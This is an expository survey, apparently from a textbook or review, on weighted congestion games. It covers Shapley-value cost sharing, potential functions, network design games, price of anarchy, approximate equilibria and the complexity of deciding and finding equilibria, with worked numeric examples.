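To see why the order never matters, let J(S) be the total cost of a resource when S is its set of users. We can split J(S) into surcharges q(T), one for each set T of users in S, where q(T) is added only once everyone in T is present. For a single player, q is the cost of the resource when that player uses it alone. For a pair, it is the total cost minus the two single-player surcharges, which is 27 − 1 − 8 = 18 in the example. For a larger set, it is the total cost minus the surcharges of all the smaller sets inside it. If sharing saves money, some surcharges are negative.

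When players arrive in a random order, the last member of T to arrive adds the surcharge q(T), and each member is equally likely to be last. The Shapley share therefore splits every surcharge q(T) equally among the players in T. In the example, each player's share is its own surcharge plus half of 18, which gives 1 + 9 = 10 and 8 + 9 = 17.

Now add the players one at a time, charging each its Shapley share among those present so far. The surcharge q(T) enters this sum exactly once, when the last member of T joins and pays q(T)/|T|, where |T| is the number of players in T. This amount is the same whoever joins last. The sum for a resource is therefore

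P_e(S) = Σ q(T)/|T|, over all non-empty sets T of users,

which does not depend on the order. Adding up P_e over all resources gives a function P of the outcome. We can treat whichever player is about to move as the last to have joined, so P changes by exactly the change in that player's cost.

Kollias and Roughgarden (2015), in *Restoring Pure Equilibria to Weighted Congestion Games*, proved that with Shapley shares, every weighted congestion game has an exact potential, and therefore a pure equilibrium that improving moves will reach. They show that the order does not matter by computing the coefficient of each J(T) in the sum, which is (|T| − 1)!·(k − |T|)!/k! for k users. For two users every coefficient is ½, so the potential in the example is (1 + 8 + 27)/2 = 18. Klimm and Schmand (2018), in *Sharing Non-Anonymous Costs of Multiple Resources Optimally*, point out that the proof works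 even if the total cost depends on the users' identities and not just their weights.

If the cost per unit of weight is ax + b, players i and j together create a surcharge of 2a·w_i·w_j, and larger sets create none. Each player's half, a·w_i·w_j, equals what that player already pays for the other's presence under proportional sharing. The two rules therefore agree for affine costs, and Kollias and Roughgarden note that in general they agree only for such costs.

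In Milchtaich's six-road game, the rule changes only the shares on the road from O to U, because that is the only road whose cost is not affine. If both players use it, the light player's share rises from 10.125 to 11.25. When the heavy player goes through U, the zigzag therefore costs the light player 31.25, which is more than the 31 for the direct road. This removes the last move in the old cycle. The light player stays on the direct road and the heavy player stays on the route through U.

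The proof also allows a player to put different amounts on a resource, since changing the amount has the same effect as leaving and rejoining with the new amount. In Rosenthal's game with a taxi dispatcher, suppose the driver and one taxi are on road 2 and the other taxi is on road 1. Under the original cost shares, moving both taxis to road 2 lowered the dispatcher's cost from 15 to 14, but under Shapley shares the move would raise that cost to 16.5. The driver's cost is 6 and would be 7 on road 1, so this outcome is an equilibrium. *Existence and Efficiency of Equilibria for Cost-Sharing in Generalized Weighted Congestion Games* (Gairing, Kollias and Kotsialou, 2020) proves that equilibria exist for players who control several flows, each with its own origin and destination.

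### Unequal splits

A designer who wants to favour some players can give each player i a fixed positive number λ_i and divide every surcharge in proportion to these numbers instead of equally. The resulting charges are weighted Shapley values. When player i is the last of T to join, its share of the surcharge q(T) is q(T)·λ_i/λ(T), where λ(T) is the sum of the numbers for the players in T. Dividing this share by λ_i leaves q(T)/λ(T), which again does not depend on who joins last. The sum of these terms is a weighted potential with factors λ_i.

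The numbers λ_i need not depend on the players' weights. If they do, and a player's weight varies with its strategy, its λ_i also varies and the proof fails. Gairing, Kollias and Kotsialou show that under some rules of this kind, games in which players control several flows can lack an equilibrium. They conclude that the equal split is essentially the only rule that guarantees an equilibrium for such players without treating them differently by name.

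### Computing the shares

Computing a proportional share takes one multiplication, but computing a Shapley share with k users means averaging over 2^(k−1) possible sets of earlier arrivals, more than 500 million for 30 users. Some cost functions allow a shortcut. For example, when the total cost is x³, no set of more than three players has a surcharge. In general, the designer can estimate the shares by sampling random orders, as Feldotto, Gairing and colleagues (2017) do in *Computing Approximate Pure Nash Equilibria in Shapley Value Weighted Congestion Games*.

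They also show that if the cost per unit of weight is a polynomial of degree d with non-negative coefficients, a player's proportional share is between 2/(d + 1) and (d + 3)/4 times its Shapley share. For d = 1, both limits are 1, so the two shares are equal.

A priority rule is easier to compute. The designer fixes one order of the players and charges each user of a resource for the increase in total cost it causes when the users are added in that order. With the light player first, the charges in the example are 1 and 26. No player's charge depends on those who come later, so the players reach an equilibrium if each makes its best choice once, in this order. The drawback is that the rule favors players who come earlier in the order.

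### How good the equilibria are

The price of anarchy is the highest possible ratio of the players' combined cost in an equilibrium to the lowest combined cost of any outcome. Kollias and Roughgarden calculated it for games where the cost per unit of weight is a polynomial with non-negative coefficients. The figures for proportional sharing cover only games that have a pure equilibrium.

| Degree | Proportional shares | Shapley shares | Shapley figure divided by proportional figure |
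|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.62 | 2.62 | 1 |
| 2 | 9.91 | 12.6 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 47.8 | 102 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 277 | 1,118 | 4.0 |
| 8 | 1.10 million | 95.4 million | 87 |

Kollias and Roughgarden call the extra inefficiency modest. That is fair for low degrees, but for the fourth-power costs used in road planning, the figure is already four times as high.

For degree d, the Shapley figure is χ^(d+1), where χ is the positive solution of

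3χ^(d+1) = 1 + (χ + 1)^(d+1).

The equation comes from a chain of resources. Each player chooses between two neighbouring resources and is χ times as heavy as the player before it. The cost functions give each player a cost of 1 when they all use the nearer resource. If they all moved one place along, the cost would be only 1/χ^(d+1) for every player except the last. But a player who moves alone shares the new resource with the next, heavier player, and its Shapley share there is exactly 1. No player gains by moving alone, so the high-cost outcome is an equilibrium.

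With Shapley shares and polynomials of degree d, the best equilibrium costs at most d + 1 times the lowest possible. This is because the combined cost is at least P and at most (d + 1)·P, so an outcome that minimises P, which is an equilibrium, stays within that factor. Gairing, Kollias and Kotsialou show that the bound is nearly tight. With proportional shares, the best equilibrium can cost exponentially more than the optimum. A designer who can suggest a starting point therefore has good reason to prefer Shapley shares. For a designer worried about the worst equilibrium, Shapley shares guarantee that an equilibrium exists but have a higher worst-case cost.

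The low bound depends on splitting the surcharges equally. Gairing, Kollias and Kotsialou studied weighted Shapley values in which a single parameter controls how much the split favours heavier or lighter players. Unless the parameter gives an equal split, the ratio for the best equilibrium grows exponentially with the degree of the polynomial, much as the ratio for the worst equilibrium does.

Gkatzelis and colleagues compared Shapley shares with every other rule that collects exactly the total cost, uses only information about the resource itself, and guarantees an equilibrium. These rules do not include proportional sharing. If total costs are increasing and convex, none of them has a lower price of anarchy than Shapley shares.

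### Which rules guarantee an equilibrium

Gopalakrishnan, Marden and Wierman (2014) proved a converse in *Potential Games are Necessary to Ensure Pure Nash Equilibria in Cost Sharing Games*. It applies to a fixed set of players and any collection of total cost functions J, with a rule for dividing each one. If every game built from these resources has a pure equilibrium, whatever the strategy sets, then the rule must be a generalised weighted Shapley value. "Generalised" means that the designer may also sort the players into classes that arrive one after another, so that each surcharge falls only on the members of T in the class that arrives last. Priority rules are the extreme case, with one player in each class.

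All these rules produce a weighted potential or, if there are several classes, a list of potentials that decreases in dictionary order whenever a player makes an improving move. Doing without a potential therefore gives a designer no additional rules to choose from, even though many games without a potential have equilibria.

The proof rules out every other rule by constructing games without an equilibrium. If a rule collects exactly the total cost, these games show that it must

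- charge nothing to players who do not affect the cost, and ignore them when charging the others
- divide each surcharge separately, with no negative fractions
- divide surcharges between any two players in the same ratio, whichever set they belong to
- keep the ratios for different pairs consistent, so that one set of numbers λ_i explains them all.

Proportional sharing with a cost of x² per unit of weight breaks the third condition. Players of weights 1 and 2 divide their joint surcharge of 18 into 8 and 10. If a third player of weight z joins them, the three share a further surcharge of 12z equally. No fixed pair of numbers for the first two players gives both a ratio of 8 to 10 and equal shares. But with a cost of 2^x per unit of weight, the first two players split their surcharge of 14 into 6 and 8, and they keep this ratio of 3 to 4 in every larger set. Proportional sharing is then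 a weighted Shapley value, so exponential costs guarantee an equilibrium without any change to the sharing rule.

The theorem has several assumptions that a designer might be able to avoid:

- **All strategy sets are possible.** In singleton and matroid games, for instance, proportional sharing is enough if the cost per unit of weight never falls with load. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues leave open how rich the strategy sets must be for their theorem to hold.
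- **Shares are local.** They depend only on the resource's total cost function and its users, and resources with the same function use the same rule. A rule that looks at what players do elsewhere is outside the theorem.
- **Costs add up across resources.** Bottleneck games do not meet this condition.
- **The designer knows the costs.** If players have private information about how much they value their options, the designer also has to give them a reason to reveal it.

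The theorem also covers rules whose charges do not add up to the total cost. Such a rule must be a generalised weighted Shapley value for the total it collects. One such rule charges each player the full increase in cost it causes when it arrives last. In the x³ example, the charges are 19 and 26, which add up to 45 instead of 27. Computing each charge takes only two values of the total cost J, and J summed over resources is an exact potential, so the outcome with the lowest total cost is an equilibrium. However, the designer collects more than the total cost or, when sharing saves money, less.

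### Sharing a fixed cost

In a network design game, players build the links they need, and the users of each link split its fixed cost γ. With proportional sharing, the cost per unit of weight is γ/x, which falls as the load x rises.

If two players share a link, they save γ compared with building one each. Player i pays γ·w_i/(w_i + w_j), so its part of the saving is γ·w_j/(w_i + w_j). The players therefore divide the saving in inverse proportion to their weights. This is a weighted Shapley value with λ_i = 1/w_i, which explains the earlier result that two players who split fixed costs always have a pure equilibrium. Anshelevich, Dasgupta and colleagues, in *The Price of Stability for Network Design with Fair Cost Allocation*, found the potential directly. A link that both players use contributes

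γ·(w_i + w_j − w_i·w_j/(w_i + w_j)),

and a link that only player i uses contributes γ·w_i. The result extends to any number of players if at most two of them can use each link, because the same numbers λ_i work for every pair.

Proportional sharing and the weighted Shapley value can divide the cost differently even with only three players on one link. If the players' weights are 1, 2 and 1, their shares of the cost are 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 under proportional sharing, and 7/30, 16/30 and 7/30 under the weighted Shapley value.

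In *Network Design with Weighted Players*, Chen and Roughgarden (2007) used this gap to build a three-player game with no pure equilibrium. Here is their network with rounder numbers. Players 1, 2 and 3 have weights 4, 1 and 2 and want to reach the same destination. Link X costs 72, link Y costs 84, and both lead to link Z, which costs 70 and ends at the destination.

- Player 1 uses X and Z, or a direct link that costs 113.
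- Player 2 uses X and Z, plus a private link that costs 13, or uses Y and Z.
- Player 3 uses Y and Z, or a direct link that costs 103.

The table starts from player 2's choice and works out the best replies of player 3 and then player 1.

| Player 2's choice | Player 3, shared / direct | Player 1, shared / direct | Player 2, on X / on Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | at least 104 / 103 | 113.6 / 113 | 155 / 154 |
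| Y | at most 102.7 / 103 | 112 / 113 | 37.4 / 38 |

If player 2 chooses X, the other two players take their direct routes, and player 2 would rather pay for Y alone. If player 2 chooses Y, the other two use the shared links, and player 2 would rather split the cost of X with the heavy player 1. Chen and Roughgarden show that games with no pure Nash equilibrium exist even when the players' weights are almost equal, and that making the links two-way does not guarantee an equilibrium.

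Weighted Shapley shares with λ_i = 1/w_i restore an equilibrium. When all three players use Z, player 1's share of Z's cost rises from 40 to 42.67. The shared route then costs player 1 114.67, so player 1 takes the direct link. Players 2 and 3 share Y and Z, and neither can gain by leaving. Chen and Roughgarden kept proportional shares and looked for approximate equilibria instead.

Proportional sharing is enough if all players have the same origin and destination, since falling costs then guarantee an equilibrium, as an earlier section showed. Anshelevich and colleagues prove that best replies always lead to an equilibrium in this case. But if each link can carry only a limited total weight, some games have no equilibrium even when all players share both endpoints, according to *Capacitated network design games with weighted players*.

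Proportional sharing can also make the best equilibrium expensive. In an example by Anshelevich and colleagues, k players have weights 1, 2, 4 and so on. They could all share a link that costs 1, but each also has a private link that costs 1/2. The heaviest player outweighs all the others together, so it would pay more than half the cost of the shared link and therefore leaves. The same then applies to each remaining player, from heaviest to lightest. In the only equilibrium, all players use their private links, at a total cost of k/2 instead of 1.

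Weighted Shapley shares limit this kind of unravelling but do not prevent it. For every set of weights, Kollias and Roughgarden determined the largest possible ratio between the cost of the best equilibrium and the lowest possible cost. If the players are ordered from lightest to heaviest, this maximum is the sum of each player's share of a link of cost 1 used only by that player and those before it. With k equal players, it is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k, or about 5.2 for 100 players. With weights 1, 2, …, k, it grows no faster than the square root of k, and it approaches k only as the weights become very unequal. With proportional shares, the ratio can be as large as the players' total weight divided by the weight of the lightest player.

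## Approximate equilibria and the difficulty of deciding existence

The cubic game on a rectangle has no pure equilibrium, but one state is nearly an equilibrium. When players 1 and 2 share a long side, player 1 cannot lower its cost by moving, and player 2 can lower its cost only from 81 to 80. If player 2 ignored savings of about 1%, no player would move.

An α-approximate equilibrium is an outcome in which no player can cut its cost by more than a factor α by changing strategy alone:

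C_i(s) ≤ α · C_i(t_i, s_−i) for every player i and every strategy t_i in S_i.

An α-approximate equilibrium with α = 1 is an ordinary pure equilibrium. The cubic game has an approximate equilibrium with α = 81/80. Hansknecht, Klimm and Skopalik, in *Approximate Pure Nash Equilibria in Weighted Congestion Games* (2014), point out that the early counterexamples are nearly stable too. The game by Fotakis and colleagues has an approximate equilibrium with α = 12/11, and the one by Goemans and colleagues has one with α = 61/60. Hansknecht, Klimm and Skopalik also study how large α must be to guarantee an approximate equilibrium in every game with cost functions from a given family. For polynomials of degree 4, which include the fourth-power costs used in road planning, the smallest such α lies between 1.153 and 2.326.

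### Potentials that allow for small improvements

An α-approximate potential is a function P of the outcome that falls whenever a player cuts its cost by more than a factor α, but may rise when a player makes a smaller improvement. As with an exact potential, the outcome that minimises P in a finite game is an α-approximate equilibrium, and players who move only when they can cut their cost by more than a factor α must eventually stop. Hansknecht and colleagues conclude that routers with quadratic delays should keep their routes unless a new one cuts the delay by a factor of at least 4/3, which would prevent them from switching back and forth forever.

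*On approximate pure Nash equilibria in weighted congestion games with polynomial latencies* (Caragiannis and Fanelli, 2019) gives a test for approximate potentials that can be applied one resource at a time. Let P be a sum of terms, one for each resource, that depend only on who uses that resource. If a player joining a resource always raises its term by between m and M times the player's weight-scaled cost there, then P is an approximate potential with α = M/m.

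To see why, let player i move from s_i to t_i. The change in P is at most

w_i · (M · (costs on resources joined) − m · (costs on resources left)).

The resources that player i keeps cost it the same before and after the move. Since M ≥ m and costs are not negative, including them in both sums cannot make the expression smaller. The change in P is therefore at most

w_i · (M · C_i(t_i, s_−i) − m · C_i(s)),

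which is negative if the move cuts the player's cost by more than a factor M/m. An exact potential for the weight-scaled costs has M = m = 1.

### A bound for polynomial costs

For a resource that costs x^k at load x, Caragiannis and Fanelli use the term

P_e(s) = (x_e^(k+1) + k · Σ w_i^(k+1)) / (k + 1), where the sum runs over the users of e.

With k = 1, this is the affine potential. For higher powers, P_e still rises by exactly the right amount when a player joins an empty resource, but by too little when other players already use it.

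When k = 2, a player of weight w who joins a resource with load y has a weight-scaled cost of w(w² + 2wy + y²), while P_e rises by w(w² + wy + y²). The cost exceeds this rise by w · wy, which is at most a quarter of the cost because wy ≤ (w + y)²/4. So m = 3/4 and M = 1, and every weighted game with quadratic costs has a 4/3-approximate equilibrium.

The shortfall is largest when y = w. If a player of weight 1 joins another of weight 1, the joining player's cost is 4 and P_e rises by 3.

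For cubic costs, the two expressions are

- cost: w · (w³ + 3w²y + 3wy² + y³)
- rise in P_e: w · (w³ + w²y + (3/2)wy² + y³).

Each coefficient in the second line is between one third and one times the coefficient above it. In general, the coefficient of y^t in the rise is 1/(k + 1 − t) times the corresponding coefficient in the cost for t ≥ 1, and the two are equal for t = 0. These fractions lie between 1/k and 1, so α = k is enough. A resource whose cost has several terms can be split into one resource for each term, so every game with polynomial costs of degree d and non-negative coefficients has a d-approximate equilibrium. Maximising the ratio itself, instead of comparing coefficients, gives smaller factors of 1.785 for degree 3 and 2.326 for degree 4.

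The ratio is close to 1 when the other users of a resource far outweigh the player who joins. Caragiannis and Fanelli show that α = exp(1/τ) is enough if, on every resource with cost a·x^k, the other users always weigh at least τ·k times as much as any one user. For example, α is about 1.11 if costs are fourth powers and players always share with 40 times their own weight. The condition must hold in every outcome, including those in which everyone who can avoid a resource does so. In practice, each resource therefore needs a heavy load that cannot move elsewhere.

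### Earlier guarantees of d! and d + 1

In 2011, Caragiannis and three co-authors proved the first guarantee for every degree. They replaced the costs with slightly different ones that have an exact potential. If players of weights u and v share a resource with cost function x², each has a cost of u² + 2uv + v² per unit of weight. The altered cost is 2(u² + uv + v²), in which u², uv and v² have the same coefficient.

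With weights 1 and 2, the altered cost is 2 for the lighter player alone, 8 for the heavier player alone, and 14 for each when they share. If the players join one at a time, their costs multiplied by their weights add up to 1 × 2 + 2 × 14 = 30 when the lighter player joins first and 2 × 8 + 1 × 14 = 30 when the heavier player does. With the original costs, the totals were 19 and 17.

For degree d, the altered cost is between 1 and d! times the real cost. In an equilibrium of the altered game, a player's real cost is at most its altered cost, which is at most the altered cost of any alternative. The alternative's altered cost is at most d! times its real cost, so this equilibrium is a d!-approximate equilibrium of the original game.

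Hansknecht and colleagues kept the real costs and fixed the order in which players join each resource, from lightest to heaviest. Their potential is the sum of each player's cost on joining, scaled by the player's weight. If the player who moves is not the heaviest on a resource, it is not the last to join, so the sum does not change by exactly the player's cost. They show that the error is at most d times the player's new cost, which gives α = d + 1.

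For low degrees, they got better results by adding the heaviest players first. This gives the same values of 4/3, 1.785 and 2.326 as the potential above. (Caragiannis and Fanelli describe the two formulas for α as different, but replacing the ratio of the weights with its inverse turns one into the other. The heaviest-first potential therefore also guarantees a factor of d, which Hansknecht and colleagues did not notice.)

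A narrow range of weights can also help. Ren and colleagues cite a result from *The Price of Stability of Weighted Congestion Games* that an α-approximate equilibrium exists for α = 2W(d + 1)/(2W + d + 1) if all weights lie between 1 and W. For d = 4, this gives α = 2.22 when W = 2 and α = 1.43 when W = 1. The formula is not tight, because an exact equilibrium exists when W = 1 and all players have equal weights.

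Approximate equilibria can also have a low combined cost. When a player joins a resource that costs x^k at load x, the combined weight-scaled cost of the resource's users rises by between 1 and k + 1 times the player's own weight-scaled cost there. The combined cost is therefore an approximate potential with α = d + 1, so the outcome with the lowest combined cost is a (d + 1)-approximate equilibrium. Caragiannis and Fanelli also find a d-approximate equilibrium that costs at most 1 + 1/d times the minimum.

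### Concave, falling and arbitrary costs

If costs are concave, meaning they rise more and more slowly, as √x does, every game has a 3/2-approximate equilibrium. Hansknecht and colleagues stated this in 2014 but left out part of the proof, and Giannakopoulos and Poças gave a complete proof.

For a resource with cost function c, they use the same potential as for affine costs, the area under c plus half of Σ w_i · c(w_i). When a player of weight w joins a load of y, the area grows by at most w · c(y + w). Because c is concave, it also grows by at least w times the average of c(y) and c(y + w). With the extra term, the total rise is therefore at least

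(w/2) · (c(y + w) + c(y) + c(w)) ≥ w · c(y + w),

since a non-negative concave function satisfies c(y) + c(w) ≥ c(y + w). The rise is at most 3/2 times the cost because c(w) ≤ c(y + w), so M/m = 3/2.

An exact equilibrium does not always exist. In the rectangle whose sides cost √x and 0.35x, some player can always cut its cost by a factor of 1.013.

When users split fixed bills, costs fall as the load rises. For these games, Giannakopoulos and Poças show that an α-approximate equilibrium exists with α = 1 + ln W, where W is the ratio of the heaviest player's weight to the lightest's and is at least 2. For W = 4, as in the three-player network without an exact equilibrium, α is about 2.4, compared with about 3.8 under Chen and Roughgarden's earlier bound.

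For any costs that never fall with the load, Christodoulou and colleagues prove that a game with n players has an n-approximate equilibrium. The potential is simply the sum of the players' unscaled costs. Suppose player i switches to t_i. Another player's cost can rise only on resources that player i joins, and by no more than player i now pays there. Each of the other n − 1 players therefore loses at most C_i(t_i, s_−i), and the sum changes by at most

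n · C_i(t_i, s_−i) − C_i(s).

This is negative whenever player i cuts its cost by more than a factor n.

### Games without an approximate equilibrium

To find out how good these guarantees are, Christodoulou and colleagues built games in which some player can always make a large improvement. One heavy player has weight 1, and n light players each have weight w. The resources are a_0, …, a_n and b_0, …, b_n. At load x, a_0 and b_0 each cost x^k, and the others each cost β·x^d.

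- The heavy player uses either all the a's or all the b's.
- Light player i uses either a_0 and b_i, or b_0 and a_i.

By symmetry, we can assume that the heavy player is on the a's. If no light player is on a_0, each light player shares one of the other a's with the heavy player. The heavy player can then avoid sharing those resources by moving to the b's, though it then shares b_0 with all of the light players. If some light player is on a_0, that player can move to b_0 and a_i. The parameters make each move worthwhile for the player who makes it.

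With n = 1, the resources form the rectangle from the earlier counterexamples. For d = 2, k = 1, w = 0.3 and β = 0.58, the costs per unit of weight are as follows.

| | Heavy player's cost | Light player's cost |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing a resource that costs x | 1.3 + 0.58 = 1.88 | 1.3 + 0.0522 = 1.3522 |
| Sharing a resource that costs 0.58x² | 1 + 0.9802 = 1.9802 | 0.3 + 0.9802 = 1.2802 |

The heavy player prefers to share a linear resource and can cut its cost by a factor of 1.9802/1.88 = 1.053. The light player prefers to share a quadratic resource and can cut its cost by a factor of 1.3522/1.2802 = 1.056. Some player can therefore always cut its cost by a factor of at least 1.053. The earlier game with costs 2x² and 9x has the same structure, but its heavy player can cut its cost by a factor of only 1.029.

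Choosing the best parameters gives the lower bounds in the last column of this table. The other columns give values of α that are always enough.

| Degree | d! | d + 1 | d | Best guarantee | Not always possible below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1.333 | 1.054 |
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1.785 | 1.107 |
| 4 | 24 | 5 | 4 | 2.326 | 1.153 |

Hansknecht and colleagues had already found the lower bounds for these degrees and proved that they are tight for two players. For instance, every two-player game with quadratic costs has an approximate equilibrium with α of about 1.054. (Their table prints 1.074 for degree 3, which must be a mistake. With w = 0.3 and β = 0.4025, the two improvements are both by a factor of about 1.107.)

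For higher degrees, more light players give a better bound. Two players can't give a bound above 2, because every n-player game has an n-approximate equilibrium. Christodoulou and colleagues let the number of light players grow with d and give each one weight w = (ln d)/(2d), so (1 + w)^d is about √d. A light player then adds very little to the load but multiplies the heavy player's cost on a steep resource by about √d. For large d, some of these games have no α-approximate equilibrium for any α below √d/(2 ln d). This bound grows slowly and is only about 5.4 at d = 10,000.

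That leaves a wide gap up to d. Caragiannis and Fanelli conjecture that no potential that passes their resource-by-resource test can give a better guarantee than d. Their results for degrees 2 to 4 are better than d, so the conjecture can only concern large degrees. Christodoulou and colleagues suspect that closing the gap may take new methods, because all the existing guarantees rely on potential functions.

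For arbitrary non-decreasing costs, the bounds are much closer together. With two players, of weights 1 and ½, the same rectangle works with costs that jump once. One pair of opposite sides costs 1 from load 1 upwards, and the other pair costs 0.618 from load 1.5 upwards. All sides are free below those loads.

| | Heavy player's cost | Light player's cost |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing a side that costs 1 | 1 | 1 |
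| Sharing a side that costs 0.618 | 1.618 | 0.618 |

Any dissatisfied player can cut its cost by a factor of 1.618, the golden ratio. With n players of weights 1, ½, ¼ and so on, the factor is the positive solution of (x + 1)^(n−1) = x^n, which grows like n/ln n. It is 2.15 for three players, 5.06 for ten and 28.9 for a hundred, compared with guarantees of 3, 10 and 100.

### Deciding whether an equilibrium exists

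Dunkel and Schulz showed that deciding whether a weighted congestion game has a pure Nash equilibrium is strongly NP-hard. No polynomial-time algorithm can therefore decide this unless P = NP, even if all the numbers in the game are small. According to Christodoulou and colleagues, Dunkel and Schulz extended the counterexample by Fotakis and co-authors and used costs that rise in steps. Their proof starts from 3-Partition, the problem of dividing a list of numbers into groups of three with equal sums.

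Christodoulou and colleagues proved that approximate equilibria are in general no easier to detect than exact ones. For each α and each degree d ≥ 2, either every game with polynomial costs of degree d has an α-approximate equilibrium, or deciding whether a game has one is NP-hard. The problem is NP-hard for every α below the lower bounds given earlier, and trivial for α ≥ d because an equilibrium always exists. For arbitrary non-decreasing costs, it is NP-hard for α up to roughly n/ln n.

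The proof turns a circuit of NAND gates into a congestion game. A NAND gate outputs 0 if both inputs are 1 and outputs 1 otherwise. Each gate has a player, whose two strategies, "zero" and "one", represent the gate's output, and two resources, one for each value. A player that chooses "one" uses the "one" resource of its own gate and of every gate it feeds into, and similarly for "zero". So each resource has at most three users, the gate's own player and the two that supply its inputs.

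For d = 2, the "one" resource costs x² and the "zero" resource costs 3x², both multiplied by a factor for that gate. The gate's player then has these costs on its own gate, before multiplication:

| Inputs | Cost of "one" | Cost of "zero" | Player's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 1 | 9 | 3 | Zero |
| One of each | 4 | 12 | One |
| Both 0 | 1 | 27 | One |

The correct output always has a lower cost than the incorrect one, by a factor of at least 3. Each gate's costs are multiplied by a scaling factor at least 55 times that of any gate it feeds into, so costs further along the circuit barely matter. For general d, the ratio between the costs of the incorrect and correct outputs is close to 3^(d/2).

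The circuit's input players have no incentive to switch from either value. Each one feeds a single gate whose other input is fixed at 1. For d = 2, an input player's cost would rise from 3 to 9 if it switched from 0 to 1, and from 4 to 12 if it switched from 1 to 0. Every assignment of input values therefore leads to exactly one equilibrium, in which the gates compute the circuit's output.

All the players in this circuit game have equal weights, so an equilibrium exists. But for α below 3^(d/2), it is NP-hard to decide whether there is an α-approximate equilibrium in which the output player chooses "one", because deciding this would also decide whether some input makes the circuit output 1, which is an NP-hard problem.

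Christodoulou and colleagues make existence hard to decide by attaching to the circuit game a weighted game G that has no α-approximate equilibrium. They shrink the weights in G until its players' total weight is less than that of one circuit player. They then add the resources of G to the output player's "one" strategy and give each player in G the option of using a separate resource with a constant cost.

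- If the circuit outputs 1, the output player uses every resource in G. This makes them so expensive for the small players that all of them take the exit, and the whole game is in equilibrium.
- If the circuit outputs 0, the resources in G cost far less than the exit. The small players stay in G, where somebody always has an improving move.

The combined game therefore has an α-approximate equilibrium exactly when some input makes the circuit output 1. Each such input gives one equilibrium, so counting the equilibria is as hard as counting those inputs. In every equilibrium, each player's choice is better than its alternatives by more than a factor of α, so the difficulty does not come from near-ties between costs.

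### Finding an equilibrium that must exist

With equal weights, an equilibrium always exists, and the hard part is finding one. The relevant complexity class is PLS (polynomial local search), whose problems ask for a solution with no better neighbour. Polynomial-time algorithms must be able to find a starting solution, compute any solution's value and list its neighbours. In an unweighted congestion game with explicitly listed strategies, the solutions are outcomes, the value is Rosenthal's potential, and the neighbours of an outcome are those that a single player can reach by changing strategy.

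A search that keeps moving to a better neighbour always ends, but it may take exponentially many steps. A problem is PLS-complete if it is in PLS and a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every problem in PLS. Fabrikant, Papadimitriou and Talwar proved that finding an exact equilibrium in an unweighted game is PLS-complete. Skopalik and Vöcking proved the same for α-approximate equilibria, for every fixed α > 1.

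*Lexicographic PLS-complete problems* (Scheder and Tantow, 2025) gives a much shorter proof of this second result. The proof starts from a problem about true-or-false variables and a list of clauses. Each clause names values for up to four variables and is satisfied if at least one of them has its named value. For example, "x is true or y is false" fails only if x is false and y is true. The clauses have weights 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, so each outweighs all the lighter ones combined. The task is to find an assignment where changing any single variable would not increase the total weight of satisfied clauses. Most of the paper's technical work is proving that this problem is PLS-complete.

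In the game built from the clauses, each variable is a player with two strategies, true and false, and each clause is a resource. A player uses every clause that contains its variable and is not satisfied by that variable's current value. In the example, player x uses the clause when x is false, and player y uses it when y is true. A clause is therefore used by all the players whose variables it contains exactly when it is unsatisfied. In that case, clause j costs each of them (1 + α)^j, and otherwise it is free.

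Suppose changing one variable increases the satisfied weight. The heaviest clause whose status changes, say clause j, must go from unsatisfied to satisfied. Before the change, the player was paying at least (1 + α)^j. Afterwards, it pays nothing for clause j or any heavier clause. Even if every lighter clause is now unsatisfied, the player's cost is at most

1 + (1 + α) + … + (1 + α)^(j−1) = ((1 + α)^j − 1)/α.

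The player has therefore cut its cost by more than a factor of α. For example, with α = 2 and j = 3, its cost falls from at least 27 to at most 1 + 3 + 9 = 13. No player can make such a change in an α-approximate equilibrium, so the equilibrium solves the clause problem. With ordinary weights, the proof would fail, because a change could improve the assignment while reducing the player's cost only slightly.

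The problem stays PLS-complete even when each player has two strategies and each resource has at most four users. Scheder and Tantow also replace the steps with exponential costs that have the same exponent on every resource. These costs belong to the family that guarantees an exact equilibrium for any weights. So even in weighted games, the existence of an equilibrium does not guarantee that an approximate one can be found quickly.

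The proof also works for polynomials with non-negative coefficients, but only if their degree is at least 5m · ln(1 + α), where m is the number of clauses. It therefore does not cover polynomials of fixed degree, for which fast methods exist.

### Fast methods for a fixed degree

The 2011 paper that proved the d! guarantee also gives a polynomial-time method for weighted games with polynomial costs of any fixed degree. The method uses the altered costs and handles players from highest cost to lowest. The players with the highest costs make best replies until none of them can save much, and the method then fixes their strategies. It then moves to players whose costs are lower by a large factor, so their moves have little effect on the players already fixed.

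For linear costs, the method finds an approximate equilibrium with α just above 2.618, although an exact one exists. For higher degrees, α is about d^(2d), which later methods reduced to about d^d. For d = 4, d^d is 256, whereas an equilibrium always exists at α = 2.326. Christodoulou and colleagues ask how the difficulty of finding an equilibrium changes between these extremes. At α = d, the problem is in PLS, because players who move only when doing so cuts their cost by more than a factor of d always reach such an equilibrium.

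Ren and colleagues get much closer to the existence bounds by letting players make best replies whenever this cuts their cost by more than a set factor. For weights between 1 and W, they reach an α-approximate equilibrium for any α above 2W(d + 1)/(2W + d + 1), which is always less than d + 1. If all players have the same strategies available, the number of moves is polynomial in the size of the game for fixed d and W. If the strategies differ, the limit on the number of moves is also proportional to the largest ratio between coefficients in the cost functions. This limit is reasonable for roads with costs of similar size, but it is exponential in the length of the circuit in the circuit game, where the coefficients grow by a factor of at least 55 from gate to gate.
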